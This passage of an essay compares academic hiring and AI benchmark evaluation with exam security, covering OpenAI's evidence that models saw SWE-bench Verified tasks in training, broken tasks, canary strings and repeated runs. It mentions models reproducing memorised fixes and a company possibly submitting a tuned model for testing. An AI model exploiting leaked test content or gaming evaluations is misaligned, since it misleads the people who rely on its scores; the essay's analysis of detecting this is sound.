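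University departments have a harder task when they hire, because they want to know what a candidate contributed. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, explains why the usual evidence is weak. Papers in the field list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. Authors can disclose how they used AI, but once committees judge candidates by these statements, candidates will word them carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated.

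Fortnow recommends guidelines proposed by a group of theory faculty. Under these, a hiring committee would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. It would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for instance in a longer mathematical interview or a "chalk talk" at a blackboard. Huiberts notes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that judging people on a few chosen papers is already common in Europe, including at the German and Dutch research funders.

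The limit removes the reward for mass-producing papers with AI, but it doesn't show who did the work in the three that remain. An interview can't fully establish that either. Departments, like other employers, also have time to interview only a few finalists. Because earlier works count without limit, the rule also favours established researchers over people who have just finished a doctorate.

### Benchmarks that models saw in training

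AI companies compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, drawn from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 public software projects. The model is given the report and the old code, and must write a fix that passes tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it, partly because some of the tasks and solutions were in models' training data. OpenAI compares this to students seeing the questions and answers before a test.

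This is close to item preknowledge, and OpenAI's evidence resembles what exam investigators look for. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. As with answer similarity, a match is stronger evidence when it is less likely without prior exposure. Given a hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 described a fix that checked for one, which any good programmer might have written. But it also described the fix's check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, which is even stronger evidence.

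OpenAI also had a kind of process data in GPT-5.2's intermediate reasoning. While solving one task, the model wrote that a setting may have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning later versions of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the task description didn't explicitly ask for it.

Faulty tasks can expose preknowledge too. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for something the description left out. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An exam candidate whose wrong answer matches a misprinted answer key raises the same suspicion.

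Exam investigators usually compare a suspect with candidates who haven't seen the questions. That comparison is difficult here because all three companies' models had seen at least some of the tasks.

### Borrowing the exam boards' defences

OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, the counterpart of an exam board's secure question bank. Secrecy is harder to keep with models, because an evaluator who runs a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every question word for word, while an exam candidate may remember ten. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for faults, and public ones have turned out to contain many. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken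 and withdrew its recommendation.

People who publish benchmarks can protect the files with a password or add a canary string, which is unique text that lets AI developers find the files and leave them out of training. Like an honour code, a canary string depends on voluntary cooperation, because it works only if developers look for it.

Tasks written after a model's training ended are like a new version of an exam. Evaluators can compare the model's scores on old and new tasks, much as exam boards compare response times on leaked and unleaked questions to detect preknowledge. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 old tasks and 65% of 200 new ones. The gap is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the new tasks may be harder. Exam boards check for this by repeating some old questions in the new version. A benchmark author who did the same would be reusing the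 tasks that models are most likely to have seen.

### Where models differ from candidates

An AI model's test score applies only to the version tested and the settings used. A company can change the model behind a product's name at any time, whereas a nurse who passes an exam is still the same person a month later. The new version may have trained on benchmarks published since the previous version. A company could even submit a specially tuned version for testing and sell another, which would amount to using a proxy test-taker.

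Evaluators can also run a model many times, as OpenAI did when it gave o3 each task 64 times. Each run can start with no memory of the earlier ones, whereas a person would remember the question. Evaluators can therefore easily average out luck, and they can question the model about what it remembers without worrying about causing stress or making a wrongful accusation. But repeated runs can also mislead, because a model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A score means little unless the evaluator states how many attempts counted toward it.

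The rules on help differ as well. An exam board can test what a nurse knows unaided, because the nurse exists apart from any tools. A model always runs inside other software, and its developer may sell it with a search engine, a calculator and a place to run code. Whether a test should allow these tools depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. If customers will use the model with web search, a test without it may underestimate how well the model will work for them. On a benchmark built from public bug reports, though, a model with web search might find the original fix online.
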